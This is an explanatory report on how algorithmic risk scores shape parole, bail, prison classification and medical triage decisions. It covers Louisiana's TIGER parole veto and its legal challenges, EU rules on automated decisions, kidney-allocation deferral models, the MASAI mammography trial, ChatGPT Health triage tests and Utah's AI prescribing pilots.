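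In the bail task, by contrast, the threshold hardly moved, from about 46% to 45%, but participants acted on risk more consistently. They detained fewer people whom they saw as low-risk and more whom they saw as high-risk. By itself, this change reduced detention for both white and Black defendants, but it did so more for white defendants (4.9 points against 3.0), which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether someone calls that an improvement or a harm could depend on whether they care more about the number of people in jail or about racial equality.

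Participants didn't seem to notice the change. After making their decisions, those who had seen the algorithm's figures expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

### How firm is the laboratory result?

The experiment depends on the assumption that the people making decisions saw the same risk as the people making estimates. Green and Chen call this a reasonable proxy, but it may not hold because the two groups were paid differently. The estimators could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them a reason to take the algorithm seriously, while the decision-makers received a flat fee. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the algorithm, they would have kept seeing the loan applicants as fairly risky and rejected about as many as before, which is what happened. The apparent change in their weights would then be an error in measuring how risky they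 thought the applicants were.

The bail result could also arise without anyone changing how they weigh risk. Suppose that, without an algorithm, half of the participants think a defendant has a 10% risk and half think he has a 50% risk, for an average of 30%. If everyone detains at 45% or above, half of them detain him. If the algorithm then gives a figure of 30% and everyone accepts it, nobody detains him. Detention at an average perceived risk of 30% has fallen from half to zero, although nobody's threshold has changed. For a defendant with an average perceived risk of 60%, the same process would increase detention. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some alternative explanations, including that the algorithm simply made people more confident in their estimates, but people can come to agree more without each becoming more confident.

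The experiment shows that better estimates don't necessarily lead to the decisions one would expect from them, especially for loans. The claim that people's values shifted is plausible but less well supported.

### Why courts might look different

The laboratory and field results conflict less than they appear to. The algorithm in the loan experiment had an effect that didn't show up in the overall rejection rate, and most of the field studies report overall rates of this kind. In Dane County, the use of cash bail barely changed, but the judge may still have weighed the considerations differently than before.

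The Dane County trial might also have missed an effect as small as the one in the laboratory bail experiment, where seeing the algorithm's figure cut detention by 2.4 points overall. The trial's 5.6-point rise in agreement had a standard error of 2.0 points, so a change of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance with this number of cases.

The way officials receive a score probably matters too. Green and Chen's participants saw the score as a percentage beside seven facts about a stranger, and spent about 19 minutes on the experiment. Virginia's judges saw it as a ticked box in a set of worksheets, and Pennsylvania's judges saw it as two words. Judges also know the law, hear from lawyers and have habits that predate the score. These differences would all reduce a score's influence, and Virginia's experience suggests that it can fade further with time.

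Risk assessments can also influence professional judges. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to lock up a poorer defendant and less likely to lock up a richer one. The experiment couldn't show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or how they weighed it against other considerations.

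Officials may also respond only to extreme scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but focused on extreme ones. If most scores are in the middle, the average effect will be small even if an extreme score dominates the discussion of a particular family. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a compatible result. The best rule they found for showing judges the score was to show it only for defendants with several high ratings, and the estimated gain was only one fewer error in every 100 cases.

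For a parole board, this means a stable release rate is poor evidence that a forecast hasn't changed its members' values. Thomas's 3% is an extreme score, and it might lead a panel to overlook his dodged restitution even if most forecasts made no difference. A board could test this by giving commissioners mock files with and without the forecast, and asking some to estimate the risk and others to decide on release. It would need to pay both groups in the same way, and check whether remorse, youth and the seriousness of the crime counted for as much with the forecast as without it.

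## What happens when a score settles the matter, and what does the law allow?

In July 2024, Louisiana prison officials wrote to Calvin Alexander that his parole hearing, due that September, was cancelled. He was classed as moderate risk on the state's risk score, and a new law allowed parole only for people classed as low risk. Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean.

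*An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025), a report by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, covers the case of Alexander, who was in a wheelchair. Seven criminal justice experts told its reporter that no state except Louisiana uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population. About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway.

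### A tool for choosing classes

The score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of a 2014 programme to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that it was meant to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that the prison could give them counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018, the scores became one of many factors in the parole process.

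Most of what TIGER counts happened before the person entered prison, including the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. It leaves out anything a prisoner has done in prison to reform. Alexander had once broken his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. He said officials told him nothing he did could change his score.

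Megan Stevenson, who studied Virginia's sentencing score, objects to using these facts to decide who can apply for parole, even though they may predict reoffending well. People from poor areas have had fewer chances to work, so a score that counts employment makes them less likely to qualify. Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people more often, so drug convictions partly measure policing.

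Alexander's rating looks absurd if it is meant to predict robbery, but less so if it covers any new offence, because a man in a wheelchair can still use or sell drugs. The statute requires a "low-risk level designation" without specifying which offence the person must be unlikely to commit, so a likely return to drug use could bar someone just as a likely return to violence could.

### From one factor to a veto

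The governor signed the law, Act 11, on 5 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 August. A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after that date, so the score mainly affects people who were already in prison.

Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, every member of the panel must vote for parole, and the applicant must meet conditions that include the low rating, three years without a major disciplinary offence before becoming eligible, 100 hours of pre-release programmes where the prison offers them, any drug treatment that applies, and a course in literacy, education or job skills.

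Reform in prison therefore still matters, but only because lacking it counts against a person. The table compares the law with a panel free to weigh everything.

| Rating | Record in prison | Panel free to weigh everything | Louisiana since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | May release | May release if all members agree |
| Low | Recent major offence | May release | Must refuse |
| Moderate | Good | May release | No hearing |
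| Moderate | Recent major offence | May release | No hearing |

Under Louisiana's rule, no amount of progress in prison can make up for a worse score, whereas in a weighted sum enough progress could. The committee must still consider an applicant's "conduct, employment, and attitude in prison", but only at a stage that someone like Alexander never reaches.

The marked-up bill on the Louisiana State Legislature's website shows that the low rating was already in the statute before 2024. It seems to have been one condition for parole by majority vote, while other applicants needed a unanimous vote from the panel. Alonzo Allen got a unanimous vote in 2021. He had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his warden praised his work on his addictions. A board member asked Allen whether the tool might be wrong, and he said it was. Nearly four years after his release,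 he was sober, was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

TIGER may have rated Allen correctly even though he succeeded. If 40 of 100 people with his rating would reoffend, he may always have been one of the other 60. His case matters because the panel had a chance to look for evidence of that. If a hearing could divide those 100 people into 50 with a 20% risk and 50 with a 60% risk, a panel with a threshold of 30% would release the first 50, but Louisiana's law keeps all 100 in prison. Losing the hearing matters less if hearings reveal little about risk, and the research on bail overrides suggests that what officials see helps a few of them judge risk much better but doesn't help many others.

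In Louisiana, a high risk score blocks parole, but a low one only gets the applicant a hearing. In Hawaii, a low rating creates a strong presumption of release. Louisiana's panel can therefore refuse a dangerous person who was wrongly rated low-risk, but it can't release a safe person whose score is too high. The panel's own mistaken refusals then add to those caused by the score. If the score wrongly bars 30% of the applicants who would be safe to release, and the panel wrongly refuses half of the safe applicants it hears, only 35% of safe applicants get out (0.7 × 0.5).

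### Who chose the threshold?

Louisiana's legislature set the same threshold for everyone but defined it by a risk category instead of a numerical score. The head of the corrections department approves the risk tool, and the tool's cut-off between low and moderate risk determines who can have a hearing. If the department approved a tool with a different cut-off, it could change whether thousands of people can have a hearing without another vote by legislators.

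The cut-off also came from a tool with a different purpose. Suppose the line between low and moderate risk is a 20% chance of reoffending. For choosing who attends a class, that line makes sense if leaving out a future reoffender is four times as bad as teaching someone who doesn't need it. For parole, it makes sense only if a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless refusal. A needless refusal can keep someone in prison for years, which is worse than wasting a few afternoons in a class. A harmful release is also worse than a missed class, but not necessarily by the same factor.

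The same cutoff also applies no matter how much longer a refusal would keep someone in prison. Alexander had five years of his sentence left, and his family feared he would die before it ended, while another prisoner with the same rating might have only six months left.

### The legislators' reasons

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee in February 2024 that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted the system to "run more efficiently and effectively". Governor Jeff Landry, who had a broader aim, had campaigned against early release as an insult to victims and blamed violent crime on lenient sentences and failed rehabilitation programmes. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that the governor's reforms would "enhance public safety".

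ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which makes a growing backlog less plausible. The drop doesn't show whether many of the remaining applications were hopeless. But while the board still had discretion, a moderate rating was a poor indication that an application was hopeless. Some members refused everyone with that rating, but Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, said he would not have rejected an applicant for being a moderate risk. He looked more closely at discipline, completed programmes and the views of the warden and victims.

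If the board had used the score to hear low-rated prisoners first, the most promising applicants could have waited less, and no one would have been excluded. The same Act instead requires the committee to schedule hearings, as far as it can, in the order applications arrive, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024). The most promising of those who can still apply therefore get no priority.

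Keith Jones, another former member, asked why the state should have a parole board if a score could take away its power. He and two other former members objected to the veto but not to using TIGER as one factor among many.

### Fewer people paroled

The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the first months after the law took effect. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026), produced with ProPublica, reports that 185 people have been paroled since Landry took office in January 2024, down 78% from 858 in the two years before.

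The score can't explain all of the fall in releases. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Even if all those applicants would have won parole, the cancellations would account for about 16 of the 26 fewer releases a month. The score's effect could be larger, since some people may never have received a hearing date to cancel. But Landry had also appointed five of the board's seven members, and the law had lengthened the period of good discipline required.

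Requiring a unanimous vote could by itself make release much less likely. If each of three members has an 80% chance of voting to release a suitable applicant, and they vote independently, a majority will vote for release 90% of the time, but all three will do so only 51% of the time. Real members influence one another, so the gap would probably be smaller. Still, measuring the effect of the score requires separating it from the effects of the voting rule and the new members.

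People the board released before the veto existed returned to custody less often than released prisoners overall. According to the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Recidivism in Adult Corrections* (2026), 23.0% of the people the board released in 2019 returned within five years, compared with 39.4% of everyone released that year. For 2023 releases, the one-year figures were 2.7% and 15.0%. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits careful review and supervision. But the board chose whom to release, so its group should have done better even if supervision achieved nothing. The figures show how releases turned out when the board had discretion, but they don't separate low-rated from moderate-rated prisoners.

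Many of the people whom the score bars from parole will still leave prison early, because Louisiana automatically releases some prisoners once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The board can't stop these releases, so the score only delays them. In the 2025 financial year, the board began reviewing risk information about these prisoners before they left, to see whether particular conditions of supervision would help. This is much closer to what TIGER's creators intended.

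Verite News' *Louisiana made it nearly impossible to get parole* reports that Landry made an exception to the stricter rules for undocumented prisoners so that the state could release them for deportation. These prisoners may be as likely to reoffend as Alexander, but if they reoffend abroad, Louisiana's residents don't bear the harm, so the state gives it less weight.

### Can a state change the rules after the crime?

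The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana appears to have done this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners can't lower their scores through good behaviour.

Both sides can draw on earlier cases. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), the US Supreme Court let California hold hearings less often for people convicted of more than one killing, because any effect on their time in prison was speculative. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Court said a prisoner could win by showing that a new parole rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Louisiana's rule removes the hearing altogether, so the risk is easier to show than it was in *Morales*. The state could reply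 that the board might have refused Alexander parole anyway.

A claim that the procedure is unfair would face a different obstacle, because the Louisiana Supreme Court held in *Bosworth v. Whitley* that the state's parole laws create no general expectation of release. *Parole Release Hearings* (Alagood, 2015) explains that this severely limits prisoners' due process rights at parole hearings. The rule against retroactive punishment doesn't depend on such an expectation, so Starr's argument could survive even if a due process claim failed. No court appears to have ruled on the TIGER veto, and the legislature left it in place when it amended the parole statute twice in 2025.

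### Michigan's pilot sorts prisoners without releasing them

Michigan planned to begin testing a new classification tool in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The tool helps to place people in one of four security levels and doesn't determine whether they get parole. Some press coverage linked it to Alexander's case, which involved a different system, used for parole.

*New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's announcement in full. The department is working with Recidiviz, a non-profit that supplies software to criminal justice agencies in 19 states. A prisoner's classification level affects how freely they can move, how closely staff supervise them and which activities they can join. The current system uses information collected at fixed intervals, while the new one would analyse new data continuously. The department's director,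 Heidi Washington, said prisoners should be at the level that fits their "current behaviors and needs". On that description, the new system would take account of recent conduct, which TIGER leaves out.

The department expects to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that it doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. If the present system identifies 40 of every 100 people who go on to be violent, a 30% improvement could mean identifying 52, which is 30% more, or 58, which would cut the 60 misses by 30%. Either gain could come with more false alarms, but the announcement gives no figure for those. It also doesn't explain whether staff can override the tool.

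Some of the pilot's forecasts will also be hard to check. If the tool moves a man to the highest level and he doesn't attack anyone, the forecast may have been wrong, or the restrictions may have prevented an attack. This resembles the selective labels problem in parole.

A wrong security level is usually easier to undo than a parole refusal. Staff can move someone down after a few months without incident, and the continuous reviews could make this quicker. But the level may still affect release indirectly. Prisoners at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, and many parole boards count such courses in an applicant's favour. If a tool wrongly keeps someone at a high level for years, that person may have completed fewer courses by the time of a parole hearing.

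### One factor, with warnings

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its maker kept the method secret.

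The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, for example to help decide whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but the score must not be the "determinative" factor. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. The report that accompanies the score must warn them that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too harshly, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. It must also say that corrections officials developed the tool for other purposes, such as planning treatment.

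Most of these warnings would apply to TIGER, which also began as a guide to treatment. But *Loomis* wouldn't decide a case against Louisiana, because it binds only Wisconsin courts and limits a judge's reasoning at sentencing, not a legislature's power to decide who is eligible for parole. The US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979) that prisoners have no constitutional right to parole as such. Because a state may abolish parole, it can argue that it may also limit parole to people with low scores, subject to the rule against retroactive punishment.

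The Wisconsin rule is also difficult to enforce. A judge who would have given probation if there had been no score can cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as reasons for prison. Those reasons are real, so an appeals court can't easily tell that the score changed the sentence. The judge may not know either, since Green and Chen's experiment suggests that seeing a score can change how people weigh risk without their noticing.

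In Massachusetts, a prisoner named Rodriguez tried to challenge more directly how the parole board weighed his case. He had spent decades in prison for a crime he committed at 16, and the board had repeatedly denied him parole, relying on a tool that rated him high-risk. He argued that the board had not properly considered his age, good behaviour and other facts that made him less likely to reoffend. The board wouldn't tell him why the tool had rated him high-risk or let him examine whether it took account of those facts.

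The state's highest court declined to decide whether this use of the tool violated his rights. According to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022), the court held in *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* that courts can review whether the board considered certain factors, but not how it considered them. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief urging the court to require validation and disclosure, so it had a stake in the outcome.

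On that reading, a board could note an applicant's age and good conduct, give them almost no weight, and follow the score every time. A court would still find that it had considered the right factors. Louisiana's veto is harsher but easier to challenge, because the statute openly makes the score decisive. A board that treated a moderate score as decisive without saying so might keep just as many people in prison while leaving them less to challenge in court.

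### European rules on automated and judicial decisions

European Union law addresses the difference between advice and decision more directly. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. One is helping judicial authorities in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and applying the law to a case. This could cover parole in countries such as France and Germany, where judges decide on early release. Another is assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending on behalf of law enforcement authorities. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a prison service's risk tool could be classified as high-risk even if a judge never saw it.

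Recital 61 of the Act accepts that AI may support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. Article 14, which is binding, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, understand the systems' limits, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also allow those people to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A system could meet these requirements even if the judge using it never overrode its output. The Act separately gives people affected by many high-risk uses a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which is roughly what Rodriguez wanted.

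The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit an offence. The ban is aimed mainly at predictions about people whom no objective facts connect to a crime, so it is debatable whether it covers a score based on a convicted prisoner's record. A simple points table might fall outside the Act entirely, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

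Data protection law applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A separate 2016 directive generally applies instead to police, prisons and criminal courts. Its Article 11 prohibits fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including "at least the right to obtain human intervention". A country could therefore pass a law allowing parole hearings to be refused on a score alone, but it would have to give prisoners a way to bring the refusal before a person.

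These rules may cover a decision even if a human signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a person's credit score, if a bank relied heavily on that score to decide whether to lend. The ruling concerned the general regulation, so its effect on prisons is uncertain, but the reasoning would fit a parole body that refused everyone with a moderate score. The *SCHUFA* test depends on how much the score influences the decision in practice, unlike the *Loomis* test, which depends on whether the judge's explanation gives other reasons.

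In an EU country with a veto like Louisiana's, Alexander would have strong grounds to demand that a person review his refusal. The reviewer could consider his blindness and clean record and still uphold the refusal, because European law doesn't fix how much these facts should count.

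## Why does medicine let AI sort cases more readily than decide them?

Louisiana's risk score ends some parole applications before any board member sees them. Hospitals also use AI before an expert sees a case, but mostly to choose which expert reviews it and how soon, so a doctor often still has a chance to catch the software's mistakes.

Triage means sorting cases by urgency, risk or difficulty to decide who or what handles each one. AI can play several roles in triage, or it can go further and decide every case. The roles differ in how many people's cases no human ever considers.

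| Role | What the AI does | Cases no person sees | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a queue | Puts the most urgent cases first | None, if staff reach the end of the queue | A scan with a suspected bleed moves to the top |
| Clearing easy cases | Closes the cases that look clear, while staff handle the rest | The cleared ones | A chest X-ray that looks normal |
| Passing on hard cases | Decides by default, and hands over cases when its estimate is too uncertain | All except those it hands over | Choosing how to offer a donated kidney |
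| Deciding everything | Settles every case | All | Renewing prescriptions without a doctor |

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, found that software sorted an average of 42.3% of images without a radiologist and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones. Radiologists' detection rate in the review ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, so a person might well miss more. But when the software clears an abnormal X-ray, no radiologist checks it.

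### A rule for handing over a case

A decision threshold shows what to do at a given probability, but the probability is only an estimate. If wrongly releasing someone counts as ten times as bad as wrongly refusing parole, the threshold for refusal is about 9%. For an applicant whose risk lies somewhere between 3% and 7%, release is the better choice anywhere in that range. If the range is 5% to 15%, the better choice depends on the true figure. Under a deferral rule, software acts only when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person.

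The greater the loss from an error, the more worthwhile it is to have a person review the case. Suppose that human review always reaches the right answer and counts as a loss of 0.2, on a scale where a needless refusal in a low-stakes case is a loss of 1. Review is then worthwhile whenever the better automatic choice has an expected loss above 0.2.

| | Harmful release | Needless refusal | Threshold | Worth a review if the risk is |
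|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 4 | 1 | 20% | Between 5% and 80% |
| High stakes | 40 | 10 | 20% | Between 0.5% and 98% |

The cost ratio is 4:1 in both rows, so the threshold stays the same, but almost everyone in the second row should get a review. If reviewers removed only half of the expected cost of error, the low-stakes range would shrink to 10–60%. If they were no better than the software, review would waste money at any stakes.

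The rule based on ranges leaves out the cost of a review and the absolute size of the stakes. A developer can allow for higher stakes by requiring a higher confidence level. Suppose 45 of 300 past applicants like this one reoffended, or 15%. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 19%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the software would recommend release. The 99% interval runs from about 10% to 21%, which includes the threshold, so the software would refer the case to a person.

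### Kidneys that are hard to place

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak et al., 2026) applies the deferral rule to kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients in a nationally agreed order. The kidney deteriorates while transplant centres turn it down one after another, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. Staff who expect a kidney to go unused can offer it out of order to someone likely to accept it quickly, but they then pass over patients higher on the list.

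The preprint's models estimate the probability, p, that one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept a particular kidney. About 90% of accepted kidneys went to one of those 100 patients, and transplant services eventually discarded 58% of the kidneys still unplaced after that.

The researchers set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1, and the penalty for needlessly bypassing the queue at 0.5. By the threshold arithmetic used earlier for parole, a kidney should stay in the queue if p, its chance of finding an early taker, is at least 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance should leave the queue, because leaving has an expected penalty of 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) and staying has one of 0.4 (1 × 0.4).

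Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and reserved 21,574 for the final test. They built two models with readable rules: a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each rule, they calculated a 99% confidence interval from kidneys that weren't used to produce it. These are three of the tree's rules, simplified.

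| Kidney | Interval for p | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality score and damaged tissue | 3–7% | Out of sequence |
| Good quality score and little scarring | 92–94% | Stay in the queue |
| Good quality score but noticeable scarring | 49–71% | Defer |

The system acted if both models gave the same answer, or if one gave an answer and the other was too uncertain to give any. It resolved 93.5% of the test kidneys and deferred the other 1,393 (6.5%). Neither model was certain enough for 1,043 of those, and the two models gave opposite answers for the other 350.

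The researchers used XGBoost, a more complex model whose reasoning is harder to inspect, in place of human experts to review the deferred kidneys. It was right about 70% of the time. The study therefore shows which cases the system would hand over, but not whether transplant staff would handle them better.

The 93.5% figure also overstates how much the system could safely settle. For 14.2% of the test kidneys, only one of the two models gave an answer, and that answer was wrong about 42% of the time. XGBoost was wrong less often on the kidneys the system had deferred. Even when both models agreed, they were wrong about 15% of the time. A narrow interval means the researchers know the rate for a group of similar kidneys fairly well. If 75% of the kidneys in a group are accepted early, the system keeps the whole group in the queue and is wrong about the other 25%.

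Pollack and colleagues set the penalty for bypassing the queue at 0.5 themselves, and leave it to later work to ask clinicians and other staff what they would choose. With that penalty, the tree keeps one group of kidneys, whose interval is 68% to 76%, in the queue. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold would be 80%, and the tree would send the whole group out of sequence with equal confidence. The deferral rule can't flag a disagreement over the penalty, because it responds only to uncertainty about the kidney. The researchers also assigned no penalty to deferral, although a kidney keeps deteriorating while someone reviews it.

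Deferral also can't detect a bad habit that most surgeons share. If they have refused a certain type of kidney for years without good reason, a model trained on their decisions will predict refusal with confidence. To look for such habits, the researchers asked an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 to compare 113 of the learned rules with the medical literature, from which it picked 20 publications. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight, all of which had sent kidneys out of sequence.

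Six of the eight reversals concerned kidneys whose donors had high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Surgeons have often refused these kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many last as long as others. The researchers had told the agent to give priority to creatinine, and the agent devised its own criteria. The results still need clinical validation. The reversals would help only if surgeons also started accepting these kidneys, a condition the researchers mention for one of the rules. Otherwise, keeping the kidneys in the queue would waste them, however good they are.

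The system would have flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys in the test data that had gone to waste. This is promising, but a flagged kidney still needs a patient whose surgeon will accept it.

### Radiologists who still see every image

The best evidence for AI triage comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the images went to a single radiologist and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%.

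Saving work is useful only if radiologists don't miss more cancers as a result, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

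| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The results in the first row don't establish a reduction in interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes them as a 12% reduction. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large fall or a modest rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the result only just ruled out a larger one. The higher share of cancers caught is firmer evidence of a benefit.

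The women in the AI group received both the sorting and the decision support, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial has shown an increase in cancer detection, in one country and with one AI system. It concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. The later results on interval cancers don't change that conclusion, because at least one radiologist read every image in both groups.

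Some researchers want to go further and let software clear the lowest-risk mammograms on its own. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. MASAI provides no direct evidence about this use.

### Language models and emergencies

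The safety of triage depends on how well urgency is judged. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians had independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

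ChatGPT Health advised care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well on the two middle categories. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed some cases of approaching respiratory failure and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

The advice also changed when a case description played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care. That would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to about 57%. Patients and their families often play down symptoms, so this could matter a great deal in practice.

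In one case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait, according to DHInsights. A hospital that used such a model to sort patients could not assume that a sensible explanation meant the patient was in the right queue.

The kidney models had most trouble with kidneys of middling quality, which one would expect to be the hard cases. ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least serious cases, perhaps because it tended to choose a middle category when uncertain. If a hospital let it handle the apparently clear cases and sent the rest to doctors, some patients with the most serious conditions might never see a doctor. A developer therefore has to test where a model fails before deciding which cases the model should pass to doctors.

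The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so they are less evidence than they seem. OpenAI may also have improved the product since. Written cases differ from real conversations, in which people leave things out and a nurse can look at the patient. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this study and a randomised trial with members of the public, Ranji argues that the real test is triage in practice, where clinicians still have the advantage.

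### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can act without a doctor's approval. Its first pilot uses software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Under the original plan, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the software would then handle that class alone. The pilot covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

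The software had not reached that stage by October 2026, when a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal it recommended, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. In 1,000 requests, that would mean about 65 renewals for which a doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and 87 overcautious referrals. Without a doctor's review, the 65 renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Most might have been harmless, but these figures can't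 show whether they were.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers worked for Doctronic, that the sample was small, and that the state has begun an independent review. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026, and the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused but later dropped two drugs from the list.

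A newer pilot goes further by letting software start a treatment. Since 5 October 2026, a Nolla Health app has been able to choose among eight acne creams and gels after analysing photographs of a patient's face. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how doctors will gradually do less checking.

| Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|
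| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, once a week, after it has gone out |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a reason a patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold. Even missing no hard stops in 100 patients would be limited evidence, because the true miss rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3%.

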